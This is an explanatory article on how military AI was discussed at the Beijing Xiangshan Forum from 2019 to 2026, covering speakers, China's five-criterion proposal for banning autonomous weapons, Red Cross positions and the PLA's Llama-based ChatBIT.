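# Military AI at the 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum, September 2024

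## What is the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, and why did military AI matter there in 2024?

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is an international security conference that bodies close to the Chinese military have held in Beijing since 2006. It brings together defence ministers, officers, diplomats and scholars. The 11th edition, held from 12 to 14 September 2024, included discussion of military AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and satellite image analysis to advising commanders and controlling weapons. The subject had some added importance because a summit on military AI in Seoul had issued a closing document on 10 September that China declined to endorse.

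### From a scholars' meeting to a defence conference

The first forum had only 24 delegates. They came from 12 countries according to Racicot, Simpson and MacDonald (2025) in *China, Soft Power & Multilateralism*, a study for a Canadian defence institute, and from 14 according to PLA Daily (2018), the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The forum was then a Track 2 event, meaning unofficial talks among academics, journalists and former officials, which serving officials join only in a private capacity. (Governments take part officially in Track 1 meetings.) In 2014 the organisers made it a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials and non-officials meet together. China Daily's *Xiangshan Forum was upgraded to a track-1.5 event* (2014) reported more than 300 representatives that year, including official delegations from 47 countries and four international organisations.

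A fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences explained the purpose of the change in an opinion piece for China Daily (2015). The fellow wrote that the PLA wanted the forum to give it, first of all, "a louder voice". Foreigners praised its peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols but, in the fellow's view, misread or smeared its conduct in territorial disputes.

The forum has met in the autumn since then, but not every year. The sixth edition took place in 2015 and the eighth only in 2018, and the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the series between the ninth in 2019 and the tenth in 2023. PLA Daily reported more than 500 participants from 74 countries and organisations in 2018. For 2019, the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy* cites Chinese media reports of over 1,300 people and 76 official delegations. Because the number of delegations hardly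 changed, the jump in attendance probably partly reflects a broader way of counting.

Two institutions run the conference. The China Association for Military Science belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution. The China Institute for International Strategic Studies is a state think tank. Racicot and colleagues and the Jamestown Foundation both link it to the foreign ministry. These state ties are the clearest difference from the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual gathering of defence ministers in Singapore, whose host, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, is an independent London think tank. Nimbalkar (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, argues that hosts with ties to the state can carry a discussion into Chinese policy, while an independent host cannot commit any government to anything. The argument is plausible, but Nimbalkar gives no example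 of a debate at the forum that became a directive.

China's relations with the Singapore meeting were already poor when Xiangshan grew. According to *The Xiangshan Forum and Asia's 'New Security Architecture'*, from the British defence institute RUSI, speakers in Singapore had increasingly raised China's conduct in the South and East China Seas, and after an acrimonious meeting in 2014 some in Beijing asked whether China should keep attending. China upgraded Xiangshan that same year. In 2018, East Asia Forum's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum and the new global security landscape* described Xiangshan as an emerging China-led counterpart that had borrowed from its rival.

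Chinese officials say the forum gives a hearing to countries that get none at Western-dominated conferences. Racicot and colleagues argue that the audience is self-selecting because China's critics mostly stay away, which lets the hosts steer the debate and foster an "illusion of consensus". An account by INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, supports much of this criticism, reporting that few Westerners were at the 2024 meeting to contradict speakers who attacked Washington. It also describes a blunt exchange in which Rick Waters, a former US official, directly challenged Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, over China's actions at sea and its nuclear build-up. A Straits Times report on the 2025 forum, carried by Magzter, describes similar clashes at an event with a reputation for being staid and scripted. Agreement among speakers in Beijing, on AI or anything else,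 is therefore weak evidence of agreement among states.

### The 11th edition

The theme in 2024 was "Promoting Peace for a Shared Future". On 29 August China's Ministry of National Defense announced four plenary sessions, on security cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, multipolarity and the international order, the Global South (roughly, the developing countries), and international mechanisms for security. None had AI in its title. AI was a subject for the smaller meetings. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, listed eight parallel special sessions and six seminars, as well as interviews, an experts' dialogue and events for young officers and scholars. *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions* (Li, 2024) lists the future of AI among the topics, and Racicot and colleagues mention side panels on emerging technologies. Western reporters usually cover little besides the keynote speeches,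 as Racicot and colleagues complain, which helps explain why the public record on AI is thin.

More than 30 defence ministers and chiefs of staff attended. Russia sent a deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, and the Pentagon sent Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defense. The American presence was otherwise small, and INSS noted that the former US officials and academics who attended took part mainly in the sessions on US–China relations, China's relations with Africa, and AI. Military AI was thus one of the few subjects that Americans and Chinese discussed together at the forum.

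Published attendance figures range from 500 to 1,800, mostly because sources count different groups of people. *Over 90 nations, organizations set for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Jiang, 2024) reported that more than 500 representatives from over 90 countries and organisations had confirmed by 3 September. The news agency AFP repeated this figure during the forum and credited it to state media, in L'Orient Today's *China defence minister calls for 'negotiation' to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* (2024). The figure therefore appears to be the number of acceptances nine days before the forum opened.

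Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in the Chinese-language Global Times report *Number and Rank of Delegates Reach New High*, count more than 500 members of official delegations, by now from over 100 countries and organisations, and more than 200 Chinese and foreign experts. These add up to the "more than 700" that Choi and Wang report in *China's top security conference about clarifying positions, not solutions, experts say*. Racicot and colleagues also give "more than 700", but count only 89 delegations. Ma (2024) gives the highest figure, over 1,800 participants including observers, in *Beijing forum accumulates momentum for global security*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. Fudan University's *Prof. Wu Xinbo Attends the 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024) gives the same total and includes journalists in it. Observers and journalists presumably make up most of the remaining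 1,100, but none of these sources breaks the number down.

### What can go wrong with military AI

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes, and governments disagree on whether existing international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, is enough. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify a target and to spare civilians as far as possible.

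Decision support is the use of AI to advise people who then decide. Suppose a headquarters uses a program that combines drone video, intercepted calls and older reports to rank buildings by how likely each is to hold an enemy command post. An officer approves or rejects each entry. In the program's training data, command posts had radio masts, generators and many vehicles outside. A hospital has all of these, so the program puts it at the top of the list. If the data is out of date, the program might also list a building that was a command post yesterday but shelters families today. According to Tsinghua CISS, a speaker at a Tsinghua University event warned that flawed algorithms could cause civilian deaths and that delayed data could cause excessive harm.

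If the officer has half a minute for each building, the approval is a formality. After a mistaken strike, it is then hard to say whether the officer, the commander who set the pace, or the engineers are responsible. A rule could require that the officer see the evidence and how old it is, and have time to check it, and that one named commander be responsible for the attack.

Nobody approves the individual targets of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, defines such weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". For example, a crew might try to destroy armoured vehicles on a stretch of road with a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The crew loses radio contact with the drone behind a ridge, and its software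 mistakes a tractor with a metal trailer for a troop carrier. The crew chose the road and the type of target, but nobody looked at the tractor. A rule could limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of the flight, and require the weapon to break off if the crew can no longer reach it.

Such weapons can also speed up a conflict when both sides have them. A Stanley Center paper (2020) predicted an era of "flash wars", in which hypersonic weapons and massed attacks might leave fighting between autonomous systems as the only option. *Steering AI Towards Good, Building a Security Barrier Together* (Xie, 2026), a PLA Daily commentary published ahead of the 13th forum, warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie is from the Academy of Military Sciences, the institution behind the forum.

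The time to correct an AI's error is shortest near nuclear command. Suppose that an early-warning centre uses an AI model to merge satellite and radar signals, and the model reports incoming missiles with 95 per cent confidence. The leader has a few minutes to respond. Nobody has ever observed a large nuclear attack, so the model must have learned what one looks like from simulations, and the 95 per cent figure is only as reliable as those simulations. Yang reported that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing in 2026 that AI was "destabilising the entire system" at a time when the great powers were talking too little about nuclear weapons. A rule that only a human may order a launch would not stop the leader from ordering one in response to a false alarm. A stricter rule would also require confirmation from a sensor whose signal does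 not pass through the model.

These cases show why "human control", a phrase central to most diplomacy about military AI, is hard to define. It means that people keep authority over the use of force, but states interpret it differently. The officer with the list of buildings makes the final decision but has little chance to make it well. The drone's crew controls it only before the flight, and the leader in the nuclear case has full authority but bad information. A state could accept the principle of human control and still reject any rule that would have prevented one of these accidents.

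### AI at the forums of 2019 and 2023

Speakers at Xiangshan had discussed military AI years before the Seoul summit. At the ninth forum, in October 2019, Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who directed a centre on US–China defence relations at the Academy of Military Sciences, argued that replacing soldiers with machines may make the use of force more acceptable because fewer soldiers die, but that for the same reason "it also makes war easier". Huang's South China Morning Post article, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, reported the remark. Yao was talking about the decision to go to war, whereas most proposals on human control concern how a war is fought once it has begun. Requiring a human to approve every strike would not answer Yao's objection, because a remotely piloted drone keeps its operator just as safe.

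Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, a research organisation, also said at the same forum that a race to develop AI, especially for weapons, could destabilise the global order. Delegates also worried that AI was widening the technological gap between powerful states and the rest, which is unsurprising because the forum seeks to attract developing countries.

The tenth forum, in October 2023, had a session on the international governance of AI security. Before the meeting, Neil Davison of the ICRC, who had sat on a science and technology panel in 2019, set out the Red Cross position in an article. China Daily printed a version of it on 30 October as *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* (Davison, 2023). The article is evidence of what the Red Cross wanted from the forum, but not of how the other participants replied. In the ICRC text, Davison considered the idea that AI might direct decisions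 on nuclear weapons among the most worrying, but he gave priority to autonomous weapons because armed forces were already developing them.

The ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that behave unpredictably, such as weapons controlled by machine learning. It asked for specific restrictions on all others. Under this scheme, the loitering munition over the road could stay lawful if it attacked only vehicles and its crew could foresee what it would do, but a version that targeted soldiers on foot would be banned.

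Davison pointed to a parallel with China's distinction between "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate, and urged Beijing to build support for clear legal limits. On 5 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on new rules by 2026.

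## Who spoke about military AI at the 2024 forum, and what did they say?

Little of what people said about AI at the 11th forum is public. One session covered the subject, but published accounts do not name its speakers. Elsewhere at the forum, Gilles Carbonnier, the vice-president of the ICRC, devoted one sentence to autonomous weapons, and China's defence minister mentioned "emerging fields" without naming AI. He Lei, a retired Chinese general, called that week for UN restrictions on AI in war, but it is unclear whether this was at the forum.

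### The session on AI

The best evidence that the session took place is the account INSS published a month later, which lists AI among the few subjects that attracted the former American officials and academics. Neither INSS nor the main Chinese press reports give the session's title, chair or speakers, and the organisers do not appear to have published a transcript.

The format of the AI session is also uncertain, but it was probably one of the eight special sessions or six seminars in VOV World's programme outline. The forum opened on 12 September with "high-end interviews", in which prominent guests talk in front of an audience. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum offers platform to address global challenges*, a Global Times report republished by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, lists the interview subjects as the Global Security Initiative (China's 2022 proposal for a new approach to international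 security), the Global South, Asia-Pacific security and US–China relations. The list does not include AI, though it may be incomplete.

If it was a seminar, reporters may not have been present. In the PLA Daily commentary on the 2026 forum, Xie describes that year's academic seminars as closed-door events. But China Daily quoted several speakers from a 2025 seminar on technology and warfare, so the organisers do not bar the press from every seminar.

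It is also hard to tell how much of the 2024 session concerned armed forces. The 2023 AI session was about international security, and Neil Davison of the ICRC attended to discuss weapons. Coverage of the 2024 opening gave the topic only as the future of AI, which could just as well mean civilian uses. A dialogue on AI at the 2025 forum dealt largely with deepfakes, crime and poor countries' lack of access to the technology.

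### Dong Jun and Chen Xiaodong

Defence Minister Dong Jun gave the keynote speech at the opening ceremony on 13 September. *Beijing security forum expected to pool wisdom for lasting peace* (Jiang, 2024) gives the fullest English account. Dong spoke mostly about relations between states. He said that large countries should not bully small ones, that countries should keep control of security in their own region, and that wars should end through political settlements. Towards the end, he said the Chinese military was willing to work with other armed forces to build new security partnerships, pursue practical cooperation and "enhance security governance in emerging fields".

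Chinese officials commonly use "emerging fields" to refer to AI, cyberspace and outer space, so Dong's offer probably covered military AI, but Jiang's account mentions no specific technology, weapon or rule. Xinhua's *Chinese defense minister urges pooling strength for peace in times of changes* (2024), a short summary of the speech, includes the offer of security partnerships but omits the phrase "emerging fields". Xinhua is the state news agency, and the Chinese government republished the summary on its website, so the omission suggests that the officials and editors involved did not consider technology one of the speech's main points.

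Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong spoke on 14 September about the Global Security Initiative. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong Attends the 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024), does not mention AI, but Chen may have raised it. According to the ministry, the speech went through the results achieved under all 20 of the initiative's priorities for cooperation, and China's 2023 concept paper lists the international security governance of AI and other emerging technologies as one of those priorities. If Chen followed that list, the speech included at least a sentence or two on AI. The ministry publicised other parts of the speech, such as security cooperation with Africa and support for the UN's central role. INSS recalled mainly Chen's examples of Chinese mediation, including between Saudi Arabia and Iran.

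### He Lei's call for UN restrictions

In September 2024, He Lei, a retired lieutenant general and former vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, asked the UN for "restrictions on the application of artificial intelligence" in war, according to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024). His appeal is the most direct statement on military AI by a Chinese participant in the 2024 forum, and also the most poorly documented. It reached English-speaking readers through Cheung's article, which the Jamestown Foundation published on 1 November and which cites a 13 September report on Sina Finance, a Chinese financial news site.

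In that one sentence, Cheung paraphrases the general's call but does not connect it with the Xiangshan Forum or say whether the general was giving a speech or answering a reporter. The main English-language reports from the forum do not include the general's own words.

They do contain a good deal else from He Lei, who was one of the most quoted people there:

- On 12 September the general told reporters on the sidelines that the PLA wished to be a "friend and partner" of the US military, as reported by Zhao (2024), in *PLA wants to join hands with US for better bilateral ties*. The same day, according to L'Orient Today, the general warned journalists that China would "crush" any foreign incursion into its territory.
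- Also on 12 September, Global Times published a long interview by Li and Guo (2024), *China welcomes diverse opinions at BXF, seeks harmony while upholding core interests*. It covers the forum's theme, the Philippines, Taiwan and contacts between the Chinese and American militaries.
- On 13 September the general gave a speech in a session on how China and the United States should get along. Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024) summarises the speech.
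- On 14 September the general discussed nuclear weapons and ceasefires on Chinese state television, in CGTN's *China firmly opposes nuclear war and nuclear proliferation*.

None of these reports mentions AI. In his session speech, He Lei compared fair competition to a race in which each runner stays in their own lane, and said that managing risk meant above all respecting China's core interests, such as Taiwan. The call for UN restrictions was probably a separate statement made at about the same time, not part of that speech. It was more likely a remark to the press, since the Sina Finance report appeared the day after the general had met reporters, but this is only an inference from the dates.

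Without the proposal's wording, it is also unclear from Cheung's sentence how far the proposal went. A restriction on AI in war could mean a ban on weapons that attack people without human approval, which would not affect the program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve. It could also mean rules for that program. The restrictions could take the form of a UN General Assembly resolution, which would not bind states, or a treaty negotiated by UN members, which would bind those that joined.

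It is also unclear how far General He Lei spoke for the Chinese government. Zhao describes him as a retired officer who "often speaks for China at international conferences". His call is evidence of what a well-connected PLA strategist was prepared to say in public, but it did not commit the government, which could later adopt or ignore the idea. Cheung thought the call gave a false impression of Chinese policy, because PLA researchers were adapting an American AI model for military use at the time.

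In the television interview of 14 September, He Lei said that the vocabulary of China's nuclear forces includes only "nuclear counterattack" and no "nuclear attack". But a country that only strikes back must first establish that somebody has attacked it, and a false alarm from an AI model could mislead its leaders. This is one of the hardest problems with military AI, but the published exchange moves on to Gaza and Ukraine without discussing it.

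### Foreign participants

Michael Chase led the Pentagon's delegation, but the published accounts include nothing from him about AI. He Lei told reporters that Chase outranked the previous year's American representative, whom VOV World identified as Xanthi Carras, the Pentagon's China country director.

The same is true of the former US officials whom reporters quoted. Chad Sbragia, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, welcomed the recent talks between senior officers of the two countries. Rick Waters said that the United States needed China's help "in stabilizing a world that is on fire". INSS reports that Waters and Wu Xinbo, in their debate about US–China relations, agreed that dialogue should continue so that neither side misread the other's intentions. Automated systems can add to such misreadings, but INSS does not report that either of them cited military AI as an example.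 Some former officials evidently attended the AI session, but there is no evidence that Sbragia or Waters did.

Carbonnier's speech is the only 2024 statement on the subject whose full text is available. Carbonnier gave it as a keynote at the fourth plenary session on 14 September, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published it as Carbonnier (2024), *China: ICRC VP calls for strengthening global security governance through IHL* (international humanitarian law). After describing the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on weapons, Carbonnier said it was key that "any use of new means and methods of warfare, such as autonomous weapons" should obey humanitarian law. Carbonnier then returned to the speech's main subject, the growing disregard for that law in current wars. Carbonnier counted 120 armed conflicts, up from 49 when the ICRC first addressed the forum in 2016, and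 mourned three colleagues killed in eastern Ukraine two days before the speech. Carbonnier appealed to governments to make compliance with humanitarian law a political priority and to let neutral aid organisations work.

In 2024, Carbonnier, the ICRC's vice-president, said of autonomous weapons only that existing law applies to them, which a government opposed to any new treaty could readily accept. Carbonnier had gone further at the tenth forum, on 31 October 2023. That speech, *The critical importance of neutrality* (Carbonnier, 2023), asked whether armed forces wanted to "surrender life-and-death decisions to algorithms" and recalled the ICRC's joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General for new rules, including prohibitions. The ICRC still held that position in 2024, but Carbonnier spent most of that year's speech on other matters.

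CGTN's *Xiangshan Forum offers platform for Global South to address security concerns* (2024) reports that more than 60 per cent of the representatives came from developing countries. The speakers it quotes, from Tanzania, Sri Lanka and Afghanistan, praised China's diplomacy or its Global Security Initiative and did not discuss AI. Vietnam's defence minister, Phan Van Giang, came closest to the subject when he named cybersecurity, terrorism and transnational crime as areas for closer cooperation. Russia's Alexander Fomin commended the forum as a place for unbiased discussion. A Chinese scholar told Ma how rare it was to see representatives of Russia, Ukraine and NATO together, as they were at one of the parallel sessions. The main reports quote no Europeans and no UN officials on AI.

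These delegations may have had views on AI that the coverage left out. Much of the coverage came from Chinese state media, whose reporters focused mainly on the Global Security Initiative, the Global South and relations with Washington. A delegate could have spent an hour discussing autonomous weapons in a seminar without being mentioned in these reports.

### Two quotations from other years

In a September 2026 commentary, Xie reports two stronger statements by participants in "previous" forums but gives no year, so they may not be from the 2024 forum. Carbonnier calls for a binding international mechanism on AI and other frontier technologies to stop lethal autonomous weapons from escaping effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas warns that the militarisation of AI could create a global threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and wants international agreements and transparent governance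 to prevent it.

The Carbonnier quotation matches remarks Carbonnier made at the 12th forum on 19 September 2025, when he called a legally binding instrument "critical" and insisted on an element of human control. It does not match the 2024 speech, which contains no call for a binding agreement, so Xie was most likely paraphrasing the 2025 remarks.

There is less evidence about Stergioulas. The Global Times reported in 2026 that Stergioulas was attending the forum for the third time (Feng and Shen, 2026, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*). The two earlier visits may have been in 2024 and 2025, but the report does not confirm this. Stergioulas is a professor of data science at The Hague University of Applied Sciences and holds a UNESCO Chair there, a university post linked to the UN's education and science agency. Holders of these chairs do not speak for the UN, so Xie's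 description of Stergioulas as a UNESCO expert does not mean that the warning came from a UN body.

### AI at the 2025 and 2026 forums

The record is much better for the 12th forum, held from 17 to 19 September 2025. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025), a China Daily report, covers a first-day seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare. You Guangrong of the Academy of Military Sciences said there that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and civilian technology, and concluded that countries should "remain open to technological development rather than seek isolation". Governments often draw the opposite conclusion and restrict exports, since a chip or program sold to a company may end up with an army. The remark was probably a criticism of American limits on technology sales to China, though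 Li's report does not mention them.

Ahmed Saeed, who heads a maritime institute in Pakistan, argued that nobody could stop innovation and that the task was to make it safe. Song Haitao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that governing military AI had become a "fundamental consensus" for managing the risks of war. However, people can easily agree that there should be some governance without agreeing on what armies may do.

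Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, was more concerned about unequal access to AI. In Li's report, Chen warned that the widening technological gap was reducing the Global South's influence on the rules, and said that China wanted the UN to lead. Chen also gave the featured address at a separate experts' dialogue on AI development and governance, described by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025). There, Chen identified flaws in the technology, such as models whose reasoning nobody can explain, as well as misuse, the dominance of a few rich countries and companies, and a lack of coordination between international bodies. The published summary of the address does not discuss military uses, but unexplained reasoning matters in war too, because an officer cannot properly check a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

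Carbonnier's 2025 remarks were the most specific. Carbonnier asked states to adopt a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, on the legal grounds that people must keep enough control to judge whether an attack meets the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to answer for it afterwards. Lora Saalman, who had spoken about an AI race at the 2019 forum and was now at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told China Daily in an interview on the sidelines (*Lora Saalman*, 2025) that AI and cyberattacks were speeding up conflicts and leaving governments less time to communicate.

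AI carried more weight on the agenda of the 13th forum, held from 15 to 17 September 2026, than it had before, Xie wrote. At a preparatory conference, delegates from countries including Brazil, Germany, France and Russia had discussed how to govern the military use of emerging technologies, VOV World reported. One of six high-end interviews on the forum's first day was about strengthening the international security governance of AI, according to Zhang, Yu and Du (2026), writing for the PLA's news site, but their report does not identify the speakers. Parallel sessions and closed seminars also covered AI, according to Xie.

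Senior officials also talked about AI more openly. Reports of Dong Jun's 2024 speech mentioned no technology. The minister now urged greater dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space grew, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), but AI was still not one of his main topics. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) lists six general priorities from the speech, including multilateralism, dialogue and common development.

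*AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, a Reuters round-up by Chu (2026), reports that foreign officials also spoke about military AI. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that AI was accelerating decisions while disinformation could destroy public trust before governments were able to respond. Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, argued that as AI and other technologies changed warfare, building an international order mattered more than who would be strongest. Representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos also expressed concern. Jürg Lauber, by then a vice-president of the ICRC, said that greater autonomy in weapons made it more urgent to preserve "human judgment and control over the use of force", but also pointed to some benefits of AI. Chu does not quote Lauber on a treaty, although the joint appeal of 2023 had asked states to agree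 on new rules by 2026.

In both years, speakers worried that AI leaves too little time for decisions, and the ICRC insisted on human control. Chinese speakers in both years favoured a leading role for the UN and presented unequal access to AI as a governance problem. The main change was that defence ministers and other senior officials raised the subject themselves in 2026, whereas the documented remarks in 2025 came mostly from scholars and the Red Cross.

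Reports from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 forums record no government commitment on military AI. Xie claimed in a commentary that participants at earlier forums had reached a "basic consensus" that technology must stay under human control and effective international rules, but cited no document in which they agreed to this. Xie ended by hoping that the 2026 meeting would help turn the idea of AI for good into such rules.

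## What limits on military AI does China propose, and how far do they reach?

China has proposed an international ban on autonomous weapons that have five characteristics at once. The ban would cover hardly any weapon that an army would want to build. For all other military AI, China asks states to follow general principles, which each state would apply in its own way. Chinese diplomats set out most of these proposals in papers for the Geneva talks before the 2024 forum, so the official position is much better documented than the discussions at Xiangshan.

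### From the 2021 paper to the five principles

In December 2021, China submitted a paper on regulating military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, said it was the country's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the convention (Xinhua, 2021).

In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked states to keep weapons under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also called for operator training, "self-restraint" in research, and no premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. It said major countries in particular should not seek "absolute military advantage". But the ministry assumed that states would keep developing advanced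 weapons for legitimate defence. It also objected to barriers to trade in technology, probably with American export controls in mind.

Two weeks later, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish". The headline was accurate, since China nowhere promised not to build such weapons. But the request about suspension, if it were binding, would rule out a drone that continues its attack after losing contact with its crew.

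The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, is mainly about civilian AI. In its one sentence on armed forces, it asks all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" in developing and using military AI. A month later, a reporter asked the defence ministry about reports of a possible agreement with the United States to limit military AI. The spokesman, Wu Qian, restated China's general position without confirming or denying the reports.

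The fullest statement of principles dates from April 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI in resolution 79/239, and China replied with China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It has five principles:

- Prudence and responsibility. A state should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or to undermine the legitimate security interests of others, and should try to prevent miscalculation and an arms race. China does not define "absolute", so a state with a large lead could still claim to comply.
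- A people-centred approach. Humans must bear final responsibility, and weapons must stay under human control. An officer who approves a program's list of targets at half a minute per building would arguably meet this requirement.
- AI for good. Armed forces must obey international humanitarian law, as they already have to, and try to reduce collateral casualties.
- Agile governance. A state should assess risks in advance, train its personnel and limit proliferation, but without hindering innovation or peaceful uses.
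- Multilateralism. States should support the UN's role and seek rules with broad participation. This principle concerns who writes the rules and asks nothing of an army in the field.

After the principles, the ministry makes its most practical suggestion, a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, with different controls for each level. Under this system, a state might have to check whether its targeting program mistakes hospitals for command posts before any headquarters could use it. But China does not define the levels or assign any military use to one of them. Countries would write their own laws "based on their national conditions", and nobody would inspect the results.

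The 2025 document no longer includes the request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China may have softened its position, or may simply have left out a detail about weapons in a paper on military AI as a whole.

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2025 submission mentions nuclear weapons. China accepted a limit on those in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must always control them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes the agreement in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Without such a ban, an AI model that merges warning signals from satellites and radar could stay in service even though it can produce false alarms.

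### The weapons China would ban

In August 2022 China gave the CCW's expert group a more specific proposal, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It sets out the distinction between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons that Davison cited before the 2023 forum. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
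2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China suggested a treaty banning weapons that have all five characteristics. At the talks, its delegates described the characteristics as a package, according to the *CCW Report*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A weapon with only four of them would not be banned. China wrote that the list was not exhaustive, but if a weapon must meet every criterion, adding a sixth would only narrow the ban.

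Several of the criteria are also hard to apply individually. Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could leave states free to build non-lethal autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) avoids the word "lethal" because lethality depends on a weapon's use and effects rather than its design. The second criterion does not specify whether choosing the area and type of target before launch counts as human control of the task. China itself asked for more precise tests of autonomy and evolution.

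The fourth criterion adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Few commanders would want such a weapon anyway, particularly one they could not stop and that might attack their own troops.

China had used the same five features since 2018, when it proposed them as the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online analysis, calls that definition "somewhat narrow". The 2022 paper improved on this in one respect by proposing some regulation for weapons outside the definition.

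China argued for a narrow ban because general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, and broader talks would be less likely to produce a result. Its model was the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs. A narrow ban is easier to agree in a forum that works by consensus. But blinding lasers were a practical weapon that armies could have bought, whereas a weapon with all five of China's characteristics would be close to useless.

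### A loitering munition that its crew can recall

In another version of the earlier example, the loitering munition still circles over a road and picks which armoured vehicles to attack, but the crew has a working radio link and can call it back.

The munition meets the first criterion, lethality, because it carries a warhead. It selects and attacks each vehicle without approval, but its crew supervises the flight and can intervene, so it probably does not meet the second. It clearly does not meet the third, because the crew can end the attack. It does not meet the fourth either, because its software looks for one kind of target. The software might mistake a tractor for a troop carrier, but that is different from attacking regardless of the target. If the software stays the same during the flight, the munition does not evolve, so it does not meet the fifth. It therefore meets only one or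 two of the criteria, and China's proposal would not ban it.

The munition could even count as acceptable. China requires that an acceptable weapon always be under human control, that humans be able to suspend it at any time, and that it comply with the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The crew would have to be able to use the munition in a way that meets those principles, but nobody would have to approve each attack.

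The Red Cross would not ban this munition either, as long as it behaved predictably. The two proposals differ much more on other versions of the same weapon:

| Version of the munition | China's 2022 proposal | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks vehicles; crew can recall it | No ban | No ban, but specific restrictions |
| Attacks vehicles; crew cannot recall it | No ban, but not "acceptable" | No ban if predictable, but specific restrictions |
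| Attacks soldiers on foot; crew can recall it | No ban | Ban |
| Learns in flight and becomes unpredictable; crew can recall it | No ban | Ban |

The second row shows a weapon that fits neither of China's categories. A munition that has lost its radio link is not acceptable, because its operators can no longer suspend it. But it is not unacceptable in China's sense either, because it still looks for one kind of target and does not evolve. China does not explain what states should do about such weapons.

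The third and fourth rows show how much the ban depends on whether a weapon can be recalled. A manufacturer could keep almost any weapon out of the ban by adding an abort command, even if the attack takes two seconds and nobody could react in time. China asks states to reduce the risks of acceptable weapons through training, human-machine interaction and other measures, but each state would choose which measures to take.

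### The Llama research

Cheung argued that He Lei's call for UN restrictions misrepresented Beijing's aims, pointing mainly to a chatbot called ChatBIT. Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences built it by adapting Llama, a language model that its American developer, Meta, lets others download and modify. They intended ChatBIT for military dialogue and for analysing intelligence from public sources. In their tests, it scored higher than Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also based on Llama, on standard measures of translation and summarisation. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly.

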